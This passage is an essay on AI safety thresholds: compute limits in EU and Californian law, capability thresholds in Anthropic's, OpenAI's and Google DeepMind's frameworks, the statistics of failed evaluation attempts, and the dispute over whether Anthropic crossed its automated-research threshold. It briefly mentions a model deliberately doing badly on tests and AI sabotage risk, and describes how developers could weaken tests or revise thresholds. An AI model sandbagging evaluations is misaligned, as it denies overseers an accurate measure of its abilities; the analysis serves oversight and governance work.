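Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software calculates how to improve the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24. That is 90% of the European threshold and 9% of the Californian one.

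This model would cross the European threshold if it were trained on another 1.7 trillion tokens of text, or if later training added 15% to the total. That later training could include reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on practice tasks. California's count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Without a rule like that, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving work into the later stages of training, where much of a modern model's skill comes from.

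A bigger problem is that a given ability takes less and less computation to achieve. If better methods let developers get the same result with a third as much computation each year, a model that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below either threshold. Meanwhile, budgets are growing, so more ordinary models pass the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

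A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer unusual while missing small models that have become dangerous. Raising it reduces the first problem but makes the second worse. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. That is a reasonable aim of industrial policy, but it has little to do with which models are dangerous.

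The count also leaves out what happens after training, such as the larger token budgets that made so much difference in AISI's tests. It does not reflect what the training data contained either, though the 2023 American order partly allowed for that by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

The best defence of computation thresholds is that developers know how much computation a model used before anyone has tested it. They also know roughly how much it will use before training starts, because they have to book and pay for the chips. A regulator can therefore tell a developer in advance that it will need to run safety tests. Training computation also doesn't depend on how hard an evaluator tries, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on tests. I think that's enough to justify using it to choose which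 models to examine more closely, though it can't show that a model below the threshold is safe.

### Capability thresholds at three companies

The largest developers also set thresholds for what a model can do, in voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version in early December, has four:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
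- A model could replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could do the work of all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI has dramatically sped up AI progress.

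OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels of capability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development.

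Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in similar areas. The September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. The company also sets lower alert levels, so that a model triggers a warning before it reaches the critical level.

Capability thresholds are much closer to what people fear than a count of training operations is, but it is much harder to measure whether a model has crossed them. Evaluators cannot ethically test whether a model helps a science graduate make a biological weapon by having a graduate try, so they use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks.

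### When a company can't rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, although it had not established that the model needed them. The company said it had been able to rule out that earlier models had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

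OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The next month, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level for biological and chemical weapons, and took precautions.

By February 2026 Anthropic had the same trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

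In these cases the companies put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. That is sensible when evidence is poor and mistakes could be disastrous, but each company still decides when its doubts are serious enough. Switching safeguards on also doesn't guarantee that they work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the company's report of that name, mentions an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had not noticed earlier.

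### No successes in ten attempts

If a model fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is no higher than about 26%. A model with a 26% success rate would still fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
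| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if the true success rate is 5%, a criminal who can try ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures are much more reassuring when the task allows only one attempt, for example because a failure would alert the police.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the evaluator uses the same tools and effort as a real attacker. If the second assumption is wrong, more attempts don't help, since 299 failures with poor tools are good evidence only about a model with poor tools. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

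Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often make only a few attempts, such as AISI's ten at each simulated network. Developers can partly make up for this by combining several kinds of evidence, but a threshold such as "could significantly help" doesn't specify how to combine them.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was much more like a DARPA specification. It set out tests in advance and required new ones every three months. It also required a safety buffer, so tests had to give a warning at least a sixfold scale-up before a model reached the dangerous level.

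In October 2024 the company dropped the prespecified tests and the sixfold buffer, and extended the interval to six months. It did so because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the methods. It also reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the buffer. The science wasn't good enough to predict how much further scaling would be safe.

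These are fair reasons, and the company deserves credit for listing its own lapses. But a company that can't show it has a safety margin has reason to be more careful, and the rewrite replaced the numerical margin with an informal estimate.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3, the February release, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says in it that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

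Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at the company, replies that earlier versions had always allowed for revision if rivals didn't make similar commitments, although readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

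The argument about competition is serious, and OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But making a threshold depend on competitors makes it much harder to apply, because a company that struggles to measure its own models now has to measure its competitors' too. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good safeguards. It acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell.

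### A factor of 1.97

The threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult this is. One way to cross it is if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. The policy defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold in a year, measured as the equivalent increase in computation, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to cross the threshold this way.

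In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. There it called a true figure above 2 plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

The non-profit METR saw both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

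The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so the measurement could not show whether the company was above or below the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's later range as about 1.3 to 3. With the policy's example of ninefold yearly progress, 1.97 means a 76-fold improvement in a year and 2 means 81-fold, while METR's range runs from 17-fold to 729-fold.

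Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The report on its newest model, dated 9 November, said the model didn't appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

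Counting expectations is a good idea, since benchmark scores show a speed-up only after it has happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company kept them out of METR's published assessment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. Anthropic's policy lets it decide when to pause and when to resume.

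### Old faults in the new rules

Researchers argued about whether five speakers counted as "many" under DARPA's 1971 speech specification. Today's frameworks use terms that are at least as vague, such as "significantly help" and "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic clarified its definition of "dramatic acceleration" in April 2026 because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

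A computation threshold has the same weakness as the speech programme's target of 1,000 words. Vocabulary size and computation are both easy to count and related to a system's ability, but ability also depends heavily on other things. Contractors could make the 1,000-word target easier to meet by choosing a restrictive grammar, and a developer can get more ability from the same training computation with better data or longer reasoning.

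DARPA's organisers made their vehicle look better by choosing desert routes that suited it. A developer that wants to stay below a safety threshold can instead make its model look weaker, by testing it with too little time or poor tools. It could also revise the threshold, or what crossing it requires, just before it matters. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before first applying it, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to stop. It revised its automated-research threshold on 8 July 2026, a week before the assessment date used in its August report. Anthropic published its reasons both times, and they may well be right, but outsiders can't tell how much the coming assessment influenced the timing.

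In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the companies' judgement matters more than their thresholds, just as Jack Schwartz's judgement mattered more at DARPA than the vehicle's speed.

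The choice of reviewers is better than it was at Japan's Fifth Generation workshop, where the managers picked them from among their collaborators. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. METR has also disagreed with the company in public, finding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

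But the company still controls much of what a reviewer can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose that this evidence had been redacted.

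### Where the comparison breaks down

DARPA's contractors wanted to look capable, but a developer near a safety threshold may prefer to look less capable, since crossing it can mean extra work, delays and filters that annoy customers. However, developers also advertise their models' abilities to customers and investors, so the same company may want a high score in its sales presentations. A regulator can compare those scores with the ones in the company's safety reports.

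The worst mistake in safety testing is also irreversible. If DARPA cancelled promising research, other funders could pick it up later, but a developer that misses a dangerous ability may release a model that helps someone kill a large number of people.

The break-even calculation for funders is therefore reversed. Suppose that safeguards for one model cost $50 million in staff and lost sales, and would prevent $50 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth paying for if the probability of danger is above 0.1%, and ten failed attempts at a task can't show that it is lower. The figures are invented, but the ratio explains why it made sense for Anthropic to switch on its safeguards in 2025 before it knew whether they were necessary.

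Not every threshold should be as low as possible. Filters that block dangerous biology also block some medical researchers, and a rule that covers every model doesn't help regulators decide which ones to examine first.

### What could make thresholds work better

Fixing test procedures in advance would prevent many arguments. Anthropic could do this for each model shortly before testing, since it is right that a list of tests written in 2023 would be useless by 2026. It could publish the number of attempts, the tools, the token budget and the result that would count as crossing the threshold. When it replaces a test, it could run the old and new versions on the same model to show how much of any change in the score comes from the test.

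Safety margins are useful only if someone can estimate how long they last. At ninefold progress a year, the old sixfold buffer would have lasted about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would last about five. A margin measured in computation therefore gives people less time when progress speeds up, which is when they need it most. Google DeepMind's alert levels are more practical because they don't require a precise forecast, but they do require tests on which models can still score higher. According to the analysis of Anthropic's August report, the company's best task-based tests for automated research had already reached their ceiling.

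Scheduled revision would help with thresholds that go out of date. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, but it has no deadline for deciding whether to. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. Company frameworks have the opposite problem, since a developer can revise its own threshold at any time. A rule applying changes only to the next model would let companies revise thresholds as they learn, but not change one that the model under assessment is about to cross.

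Outside judges are probably the most valuable remedy, because they can check whether a company followed the other three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside companies with access similar to employees'. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun to use such evaluators voluntarily. A law could go further and stop the developer from choosing the evaluator or having the final say over redactions. Some secrecy would still be necessary, because evidence about how to speed up AI research would help competitors. A government body could read that evidence in confidence and publish its own verdict on whether the company had crossed the threshold.
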